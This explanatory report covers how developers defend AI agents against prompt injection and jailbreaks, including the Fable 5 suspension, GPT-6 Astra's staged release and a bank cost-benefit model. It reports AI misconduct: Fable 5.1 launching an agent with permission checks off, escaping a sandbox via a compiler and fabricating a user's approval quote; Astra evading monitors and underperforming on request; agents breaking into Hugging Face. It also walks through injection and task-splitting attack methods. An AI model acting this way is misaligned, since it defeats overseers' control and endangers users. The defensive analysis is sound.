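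### Checking what the model does

A second classifier can check each action the model proposes and block the dangerous ones before the harness runs them. It might stop the bank's assistant from preparing a payment to an account the customer has never used, even if the thief's invoice looked harmless. Anthropic combines such a classifier with its probes in *auto mode*, a setting that lets an agent work without asking the user to approve each step.

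In Anthropic's browser tests, the two layers together stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded. In an earlier test of Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%.

The result is good, but the testers had written their attacks for an older model and had not tried to get around auto mode. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 1,100 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 0.3%. Anthropic also didn't publish browser results for each layer separately, so we can't tell how much the second layer added.

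Anthropic reported that the action classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 safe actions a day would have about two of them blocked. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate, partly because the classifier didn't check file edits.

Another advantage of checking actions is that it doesn't depend on where a bad idea came from. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model tried to start another agent with its permission checks turned off. No attacker had asked for this. In the case Anthropic describes, auto mode blocked the command.

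### When a blocked request goes to another model

If Anthropic's misuse filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. This is a sensible way to prevent misuse. Opus 4.8 is worse at hacking, so a criminal gains less from its answer, while an honest programmer whose request set off the filters still gets some help.

Sending requests to older models turned out to be a weakness against injection. In the test with the stronger Shade, the filters sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. Without the probes, 56.87% of all attacks succeeded, which implies a success rate of roughly 89% among those that reached Opus 4.8 (56.87% divided by 64%). In the browser tests, older models handled 16% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 but accounted for 21 of the 29 successes.

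Opus 4.8 may simply have received the most dangerous requests. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, diverted requests were no more likely to lead to a successful attack than those Fable 5.1 answered. But Shade and the browser testers had both practised on older Claude models, and real attackers have also had longer to practise on those models.

An attacker who understood the arrangement might exploit it by wording an injection so that it triggered the misuse filter and reached the older model. Programming agents are especially exposed because much of their ordinary work resembles hacking. Anthropic says it is working on how its different classifiers interact.

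The problem extends beyond injection. In Anthropic's general tests of behaviour, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse with the fallback models than without them, because the fallback models answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused.

Any system that uses more than one model could have the same problem, including one that sends easy questions to a cheaper model. The company needs to test the system with every model that might answer, not only the best one. It also needs to consider which actions the substitute model can take. If the bank's filter flagged a request, it would be safer to let the older model reply in text but not use the payment form. The customer would get an explanation and have to make the payment herself.

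### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A misuse classifier needs a cutoff somewhere between clearly harmless and clearly harmful requests. Many computer security requests fall in between, because a company looking for weaknesses in its own software asks much the same questions as a criminal.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. With this margin, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests. The margin also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, because someone who gets slightly past the blocking threshold will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

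The classifier works in two stages. A probe examines the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags any that seem related to hacking. A separate language model then reads only the flagged conversations, and the classifier uses both results to determine whether to block them. This saves money because the more expensive check runs on a small part of the traffic, but a conversation that the probe misses never reaches the second stage.

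One outside testing company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on known software flaws. The company never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone.

Honest programmers and security teams bear most of the burden of these defences. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to raise significantly fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than Opus 5. Part of the expected improvement comes from letting Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in source code, which defenders usually have. It will not look for them in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be working from, so defenders who have only the compiled program still can't use it for this.

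OpenAI likewise expected the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. They may interrupt long tasks that are not obviously related to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. If the bank's assistant used the API, a false alarm could leave a payment half prepared.

### Separating commands from data

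The defences described so far all reduce the chance that someone fools the model or a filter. The alternative, which David C recommends, is to design the surrounding software to limit the harm a fooled model can do.

Google DeepMind's *CaMeL* does this with two models. One plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes a short program, which ordinary software then runs.

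Suppose the bank used CaMeL and the customer asked it to pay the builder's invoice she emailed yesterday. The planning model would see her request and a description of the available tools, and might write this plan:

1. Fetch yesterday's email from the customer.
2. Ask the reading model for the amount and account number on the invoice.
3. Prepare a payment with those details.

If the thief had hidden an instruction in the invoice to send out the customer's bank statements, the software would not have sent them, because the plan has no such step and the reading model can't add one. But the thief supplied a false account number instead. The reading model might return that number, and the software would then pay the thief even though the plan was sound.

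CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and checks it against the company's rules before using a tool. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that fits this case:

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "always, on every path the program could take". The rule forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text. It would stop the thief but also stop the assistant from paying any invoice, since every invoice comes from outside.

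The bank could restore some of the lost convenience by taking the account number from the customer's saved payees, which the thief can't edit, and asking her to confirm the amount in the app. The assistant could then pay a builder she had paid before. For a new builder, she would have to enter the account number herself, ideally after checking it by phone.

CaMeL checks its rules just before it uses a tool, so a long task may fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. If some path through the plan would break a rule, their software sends that path back to the planning model to try again. The check avoids wasted work but may reject some safe plans, because it considers paths that the plan might never take.

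*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's *FIDES*, which uses labels instead of a fixed plan. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Once untrusted text enters the conversation, the whole conversation counts as untrusted, and the software refuses important actions such as payments. FIDES avoids this where it can by hiding untrusted text from the planning model, which can pass the text to a tool without reading it. It can also have a separate model answer a question about the text with only yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room to insert an instruction.

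Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in four simulated settings. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded, including 48 in banking. With FIDES and its rules on, none succeeded. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
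| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In banking, blocking all of these attacks also prevented almost half of the useful work. Most of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks involved reading a file and doing what it said, which the rules are designed to prevent. For example, an agent that had read a bill could no longer schedule the payment. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o made unnecessary tool calls or confused the names of hidden values. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

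Newer models seem to cope better with such restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the FIDES tests, which used different tasks and a different design. But the drop is still large enough that a company would notice it every day, while the company might go years without an attack.

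CaMeL's protection also has a gap when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. A user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address.

The first two agents to handle the line treated it as data and ignored it. But the coordinator then pasted the summary, with the line in it, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent took the whole request as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each request separate fields for instructions and data, with software that keeps untrusted text out of the instruction field. In their injection tests, average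 attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it, and to zero when the separate fields were added. Adding them lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

These designs control an agent's actions, but they can't guarantee that its answers are true. A malicious email could still get the reading model to produce a false summary. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) treats this as a separate problem. Ordinary code decides which actions are allowed, according to who supplied each input, and a model rewrites untrusted text as plain factual statements before using it. With this rewriting, 94% of attacks on the answer failed, up from 27%, while quality on clean text fell by about 4%. When attacks adapted to the defence, 87% failed. Shkolnikov proved the limits on actions, but the evidence that the text is protected comes only from measurements.

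A company that doesn't want to build any of this can follow a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, within one session, an agent should do at most two of the following:

- process untrustworthy inputs
- access sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate with the outside world

The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its last item also covers harm other than leaks, such as deleting files. The bank's assistant does all three. The bank could split it into two agents. One would read invoices and account records but couldn't prepare payments. The other would prepare payments from what the customer types and would never read her email. The customer would have to copy the payment details from one to the other, which is much of the work she wanted the assistant to do.

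The rule applies within one session, so a memory shared by the two agents could defeat it. The bank would have to treat anything the first agent saved there as an untrustworthy input too.

### Giving the assistant less access

Least privilege means giving a system only the access that its task requires. The bank could let its assistant see only the accounts of the customer it is talking to, and set a daily limit on the payments it prepares. Both measures reduce what a successful injection can do, though they don't make an injection less likely to work. Ordinary software enforces them, so they hold however many times the attacker tries.

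Broad permissions are easier to manage but protect less. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An injected instruction can make it send private data in an email that looks normal. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there. The bank would need to write rules about who may receive an email and what data it may contain, and keep them up to date.

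A *sandbox*, a closed-off area where an agent can work without affecting other systems, has the same drawback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because programmers have to configure each new capability. Programmers can also leave a hole in the sandbox. One of Anthropic's partners tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, since the model changed nothing outside the test and didn't hide what it had done. The partner has since fixed the hole.

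### Asking a person

Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's actions, as the bank relies on its clerk. This works only if the person checks each action carefully. People who have to approve many harmless actions tend to stop paying attention, which security engineers call *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But according to Hyrax, a blog that reports Anthropic's figures, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

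Anthropic sells the product and wants people to use auto mode, so it has an interest in this comparison. The testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own files. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session fits what fatigue would produce. If the classifier and the testers had made their mistakes independently, using both would have cut the share of missed commands only from 11% to about 9.5%.

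People do better with fewer and more meaningful decisions. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them before it starts work, so they evidently read plans more carefully than individual commands. The bank could apply this by asking for approval only when a payment goes to a new account, and showing the customer the account number and where that number came from. The clerk would then check a few unusual payments each day instead of hundreds of ordinary ones.

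The approval also has to reach the software by a route that the model can't use. In one of the rare cases that Anthropic's monitoring found, a deletion required the user's explicit permission, and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation in which the user gave it. A button in the bank's app would be harder to fake than a sentence in the conversation.

Less supervision saves time. Anthropic says programmers on its business plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Some of the difference may be because more productive programmers were quicker to adopt it.

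### Watching accounts and fixing holes

A developer can limit how many requests an account makes, ban accounts that attack its models, or treat suspicious ones more strictly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of security questions from accounts the company considers high-risk, and the company monitors more of those users' activity.

A patient attacker can divide a harmful task into harmless parts. Trajectory Labs' testers did this in ten sessions with Fable 5.1, asking for fixes, explanations and small programs that Anthropic's rules allow, without mentioning the target. In four of the sessions they got a working attack, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical parts. A filter that judges each conversation separately is unlikely to notice such a plan. Examining an account's conversations together makes detection more likely, unless the attacker also divides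 the work among several accounts.

Stricter treatment inevitably affects some honest users, including security researchers whose work looks like an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic offer fuller access to people they have vetted, who must first apply and wait. Bans work better for the bank than for most online services, because a customer can't easily open a new account under another name. But they don't stop a thief who has only sent an email.

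Finally, developers can pay outsiders to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic held a one-week *bug bounty* for live injection attacks on Opus 4.8, and in mid-2026 it opened a programme on the security platform HackerOne for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5. It proposes to rank reports by how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic and OpenAI both have teams that can respond to reports at any hour.

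Developers can repair safeguards quickly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Within about three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Customers didn't have to install anything, but the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. If a developer widened its filter after every new jailbreak, the filter would flag more harmless requests each time, so the developer also has to work on narrowing it again.

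## How does the risk of attack shape a developer's decision to release a model?

A developer can't easily sell a model's programming skill while withholding its hacking skill, because both depend on the same weights. Once training has produced a dangerous ability, public safety depends on refusals and filters that anyone with an account can test for as long as the model is on sale. With enough people trying, someone will probably find even a very rare jailbreak and can then share it.

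A developer that waited for perfect safeguards would never release a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which every leading model was vulnerable, although the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Anthropic also thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. The developer therefore has to judge whether its testers are likely to find the serious jailbreaks before criminals do, and whether it could fix them quickly enough.

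Leading developers have published frameworks for making this judgement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), all of the Forum's member companies name advanced hacking as a key risk. Each company sets a threshold of ability in advance, tests whether a new model has reached it, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. The Forum acknowledges that such thresholds are hard to set for hacking.

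### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

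Anthropic made Mythos 5, a twin of Fable 5 with restricted access, because filters often can't tell a defender from an attacker. Anthropic considers *penetration testing*, in which a company pays professionals to break into its own systems, normal security work. But until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts, Fable 5's filters block penetration testing along with plainly criminal requests, such as writing ransomware. With Mythos 5, Anthropic relies more on checking who the customer is and less on judging each request.

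Within days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5's restrictions and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as hacking and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic said a true jailbreak would have to get past its separate classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Many people use the word more broadly, to include talking a model out of any refusal, even if the answer is harmless.

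Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, also found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an *export control* order, which restricts what foreigners can obtain from American companies. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

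Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a program that messaged the model about once a minute. The program stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the order arrived. Anthropic's other models remained available.

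The public account of the government's reasons comes mainly from Anthropic. In the announcement that Willison quotes, the company said that the order cited national security without giving details, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Officials may have had other, undisclosed concerns, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to present the evidence as weak because it had just lost its best publicly available model.

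Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had given nobody a new ability. It reported that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If that is right, the order did almost nothing to limit attackers, who could have used another model.

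But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5. A bypass that produces harmless results in one test might produce dangerous ones for someone who pushes it further, and three days after the launch the government had little basis for ruling that out. That possibility was a reasonable ground for a short pause while somebody checked, but a much weaker one for keeping the model offline after the checks had found nothing worse. Anthropic later said the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to the underlying model.

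Outside opinion mostly supports Anthropic on the strength of its safeguards. Willison's immediate reaction to the order was "Well this is nuts". CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The comparison with weaker models is less certain because it comes from Anthropic's own tests. The company reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and the government later lifted the order, but perhaps because of the new safeguards rather than because it accepted the comparison.

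Those safeguards included the classifier that Anthropic trained to block the Amazon technique, though it also caused more false alarms in ordinary programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about how much Fable 5 refused when it was first released. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

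The government had approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on June 26, but Anthropic's foreign partners had to keep waiting. The version with weaker safeguards therefore got permission to return first, which suggests that officials trusted a list of known users more than a filter.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic argued that developers had no shared way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to step in. It began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the companies modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

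In the July draft, an assessor scores a hacking-related jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
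| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person reported it in confidence | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, and its example of CJS-0 is getting a model to produce a harmless example of SQL injection from a common tutorial (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards &amp; rates jailbreaks*).

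Suppose a security consultant finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to identify flaws in payment software. No other public model can find these flaws, and the jailbreak works on several kinds of flaw in different companies' programs. But it takes long, skilful conversations, most of which fail. The consultant needed three months to discover it and has told only the developer. The jailbreak would score high on capability gain, fairly high on breadth, low on ease of weaponisation and zero on discoverability, so its total would be well below the maximum.

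If a criminal later finds the same wording and posts it online with a program that automates the retries, ease and discoverability rise sharply. The jailbreak could then become critical, although the model's answers haven't changed. If, a year later, a freely available model can find the same flaws, the capability gain falls to zero. The assessor then stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

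Anthropic illustrates this last rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, but one that reveals it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

The total sets a minimum level, which an assessor can raise but not lower. If one of the consultant's flaws was critical, hard to find and present in software that many banks use, the assessor could raise the level even though the technique was unreliable. An assessor can also raise it when no fix is likely soon, or when combining the jailbreak with another makes it much more dangerous.

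Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, which would rate it as merely informational even though it led to a worldwide shutdown. The company has an obvious interest in a scale that gives this result. It still makes sense to compare a jailbreak with existing tools, because blocking something attackers can get elsewhere does little good. But someone has to test what other models can do, and the developer, which would like a low score, will often have the results first.

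Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests many leading models before release, so he has seen how developers handle such reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that developers listen to researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for fixing safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. With a common scale, both sides would at least argue about the same four criteria. They would still disagree, since experts disagree about ordinary flaws too, as the differing ratings of EchoLeak showed.

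Adding the scores can also give odd results. A jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly, but works on everything and is widely available online, could get a higher total than one that gives experts a dangerous new ability but is narrow and secret. An assessor can correct for this by raising the level of the second jailbreak, but then the result depends on judgement rather than the formula.

The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style scale that grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

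### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months after the Fable 5 suspension, and published more of its reasoning before the release. Its framework calls a model "Critical" for hacking if the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

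OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, had reached this level. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, it confirmed the rating, which it had never given to a model before.

Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Since the model might have seen some of the answers in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. OpenAI then worked with human experts to test Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an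 attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

This is strong evidence of ability, even though most of it comes from OpenAI, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate a danger that will delay its own product. Astra's later success on Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's test network, is further evidence. But the model has limits. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

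OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. It had concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The model still failed to refuse some requests in the company's jailbreak tests, and OpenAI relied on classifiers and account monitoring to catch those. OpenAI and outside testers had looked for new jailbreaks and rechecked those they had already found.

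As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers can do different things with Astra depending on who they are. The blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026) describes the arrangement at launch, including two levels of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for vetted users.

| Access | Who gets it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Reviewing code and fixing flaws, but not writing attacks |
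| Testers | A small group that includes the US government and some companies OpenAI already trusted | The fullest version |
| Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders, after the testers | Advanced defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Vetted professionals | Attacks that the target's owner has authorised |

OpenAI's published results for its new V8 test show what Astra can do with Daybreak Blue access, which the public does not get. A jailbreak of the public version could therefore expose abilities that ordinary users never see.

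OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user directing it, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. It added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop actions that seem unauthorised. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade these monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and its reasoning was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI reported this weakness on the day it released the model.

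### Staged access and the people it leaves out

The case for releasing a model in stages is strongest when the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. Vetted defenders can use the model to repair their systems before criminals have anything comparable. Open models may catch up within months, but that is enough time to fix many flaws. A small group of users is also easier to monitor, and the developer can quickly cut off a customer who misuses the model. After a public launch, the developer has to find misuse among millions of conversations.

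Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic and Google also offer the versions of their models that are best at hacking only through separate access tiers.

Outsiders can still gain access to a model that a developer releases only to selected organisations. They reportedly reached Anthropic's earlier restricted model, Mythos Preview, through a contractor's access. *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* adds that members of a Discord chat group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic names its products. Each organisation that joins a programme brings more employees and suppliers whose accounts a thief could use, so a developer that admits more defenders also takes on more risk.

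Staged access also leaves out many people who need protection. According to the blog post, Anthropic's restricted circle had 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by June, and Daybreak had 16 security companies at its launch in August. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software is unlikely to be included and may have to wait for a member to pass on a fix. When Mythos 5 returned in June, it went only to American organisations, although foreign companies run much of the same software. The developer also chooses which security companies get the best tools, and those left out may lose business to the ones it picks.

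Restrictions on one model do less good if an attacker can easily jailbreak another of similar ability. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but testers broke those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. An attacker can choose whichever model is cheapest to break, though Grok and Gemini may be less useful for hacking than Mythos 5 or Astra.

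### Judging safeguards before release

FAR.AI's test shows that outsiders can identify weak safeguards, and a developer could run a similar test before launching a model. If testers could break the model's safeguards for $300, that would be a good reason to delay the launch. A good result is harder to interpret. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind the ranking, acknowledges that its evaluation may have missed some jailbreaks. The evaluation also didn't measure whether the jailbroken models' answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Jailbreaks used to make models' answers worse, but the paper cites recent research finding that this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on it.

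Fable 5 went through extensive internal and external testing before its launch, but the Amazon researchers' bypass still became known within three days. The bypass seems to have been minor, though, and FAR.AI's testers couldn't defeat the improved safeguards in July. This evidence suggests that testing before release can give a developer reasonable confidence that no serious jailbreak is easy to find, but the developer can't use it to predict which minor ones the public will discover.

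A model may also be able to hide its abilities during testing. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests of ability, the model could do so without the monitors noticing. This didn't affect the decision to rate Astra as Critical, since it had scored so well. But if a future model underperformed without being asked to, its developer might release it to the public with safeguards meant for a less dangerous model.

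People also disagree about who should judge the results. For now, the developer writes the framework, decides whether a model has crossed its thresholds, and earns the revenue if it judges the model safe to release. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation, criticises these frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decision.

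In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for a law requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release, and for more checks on customers' identities. Anthropic also wants strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, and has promised the US government earlier access to its models and their safeguards. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies have been planning a standards body without government oversight. The body could start work sooner than a public regulator, but its founders would set the standards for their own products.

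If lawmakers required testing, they would still have to decide what result should block a release. They would also need rules for jailbreaks found after a model passes, including how severe a jailbreak must be before officials can order a shutdown and how quickly they must review that order.

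## How can an organisation weigh the risk of attack against the benefits of adopting quickly?

Each company that adopts a model decides how much to let it do. The bank could let its assistant prepare payments of any size, only small payments or none. More access makes the assistant more useful but gives an attacker more to steal, and a simple calculation can help the bank compare the benefit with the risk.

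### The calculation

Let *B* be the assistant's yearly benefit, *N* the number of attack campaigns against it each year, *q* the chance that a campaign succeeds, *L* the average loss from a success and *C* the yearly cost of defence. On average, the bank gains this much a year:

*B* − (*N* × *q* × *L*) − *C*

If the result is negative, the bank is better off without the assistant.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the assistant saves the bank $2 million a year in staff time, and five groups of thieves attack it each year. Each group has a 9% chance of success, as in the earlier example where every attempt had a 1% chance of working and every failure had a 10% chance of ending the campaign. A successful campaign costs the bank $20 million if it doesn't limit payments, and at most $1 million if it does.

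| Design | Expected loss a year | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on payments | 5 × 9% × $20 million = $9 million | −$7 million |
| Losses limited to $1 million | 5 × 9% × $1 million = $0.45 million | +$1.55 million |

The assistant is equally easy to trick in both designs. With the limit, it is worth having if the bank's defences cost less than $1.55 million a year.

Without the limit, the bank would have to cut the chance of success per campaign from 9% to 0.45% to reduce its expected loss as much. In Gray Swan's tests, Anthropic's injection probes cut successful attempts by up to 80%. The same reduction would lower the thieves' chance of success from 1% to 0.2% per attempt, and to about 2% per campaign. The expected loss would then be about $2 million, so the bank would only break even, before paying for the probes. It would do better if the probes' alarms also helped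 it stop attackers sooner.

The limit has to cap the total a thief can take before the bank notices. A limit of $1 million a day still allows a $20 million loss if the theft goes unnoticed for 20 days. A payment limit doesn't stop leaks, so the bank also has to restrict which records the assistant can read. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email agent that can write only to approved recipients, and warns that such restrictions can make an agent less useful. The bank should subtract that lost usefulness from *B*.

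### Where the calculation can mislead

The bank can't know *q* precisely. If it were 1%, the assistant without a limit would have an expected loss of $1 million a year and would be worth having. If thieves rehearsed on a copy until their invoice worked 80% of the time, the expected loss would be $80 million. With the limit, those losses would fall to $50,000 and $4 million, and the assistant would lose money only if more than 40% of campaigns succeeded. The limit therefore makes the decision depend much less on *q*, though a bank that expects well-rehearsed attacks would need a lower limit.

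*N* is uncertain too, and it depends partly on the bank's own choices, because thieves prefer targets with more to steal. Suppose the assistant has a good first year and the bank raises the limit to $4 million. With five campaigns a year, the expected loss would be $1.8 million, still slightly less than the benefit. But if the higher limit attracted ten campaigns, the expected loss would be $3.6 million. A bank that has seen few attacks on a cautious pilot can't assume that a more powerful version will attract equally few.

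A first year without losses is also weak evidence of safety. Without the limit, the chance that all five campaigns fail in a given year is 0.91⁵, or about 62%. The bank would have a 39% chance of going two years without a loss, even though its expected loss is $9 million a year.

Averages can also hide the possibility of ruin. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $4.5 billion has an expected cost of $450,000, the same as the assistant with the $1 million limit. A small bank could pay for an occasional $1 million theft, but a $4.5 billion loss would destroy it. It makes sense for a bank to decide first what loss it could survive, rule out any design that could lose more, and compare expected costs only among the rest.

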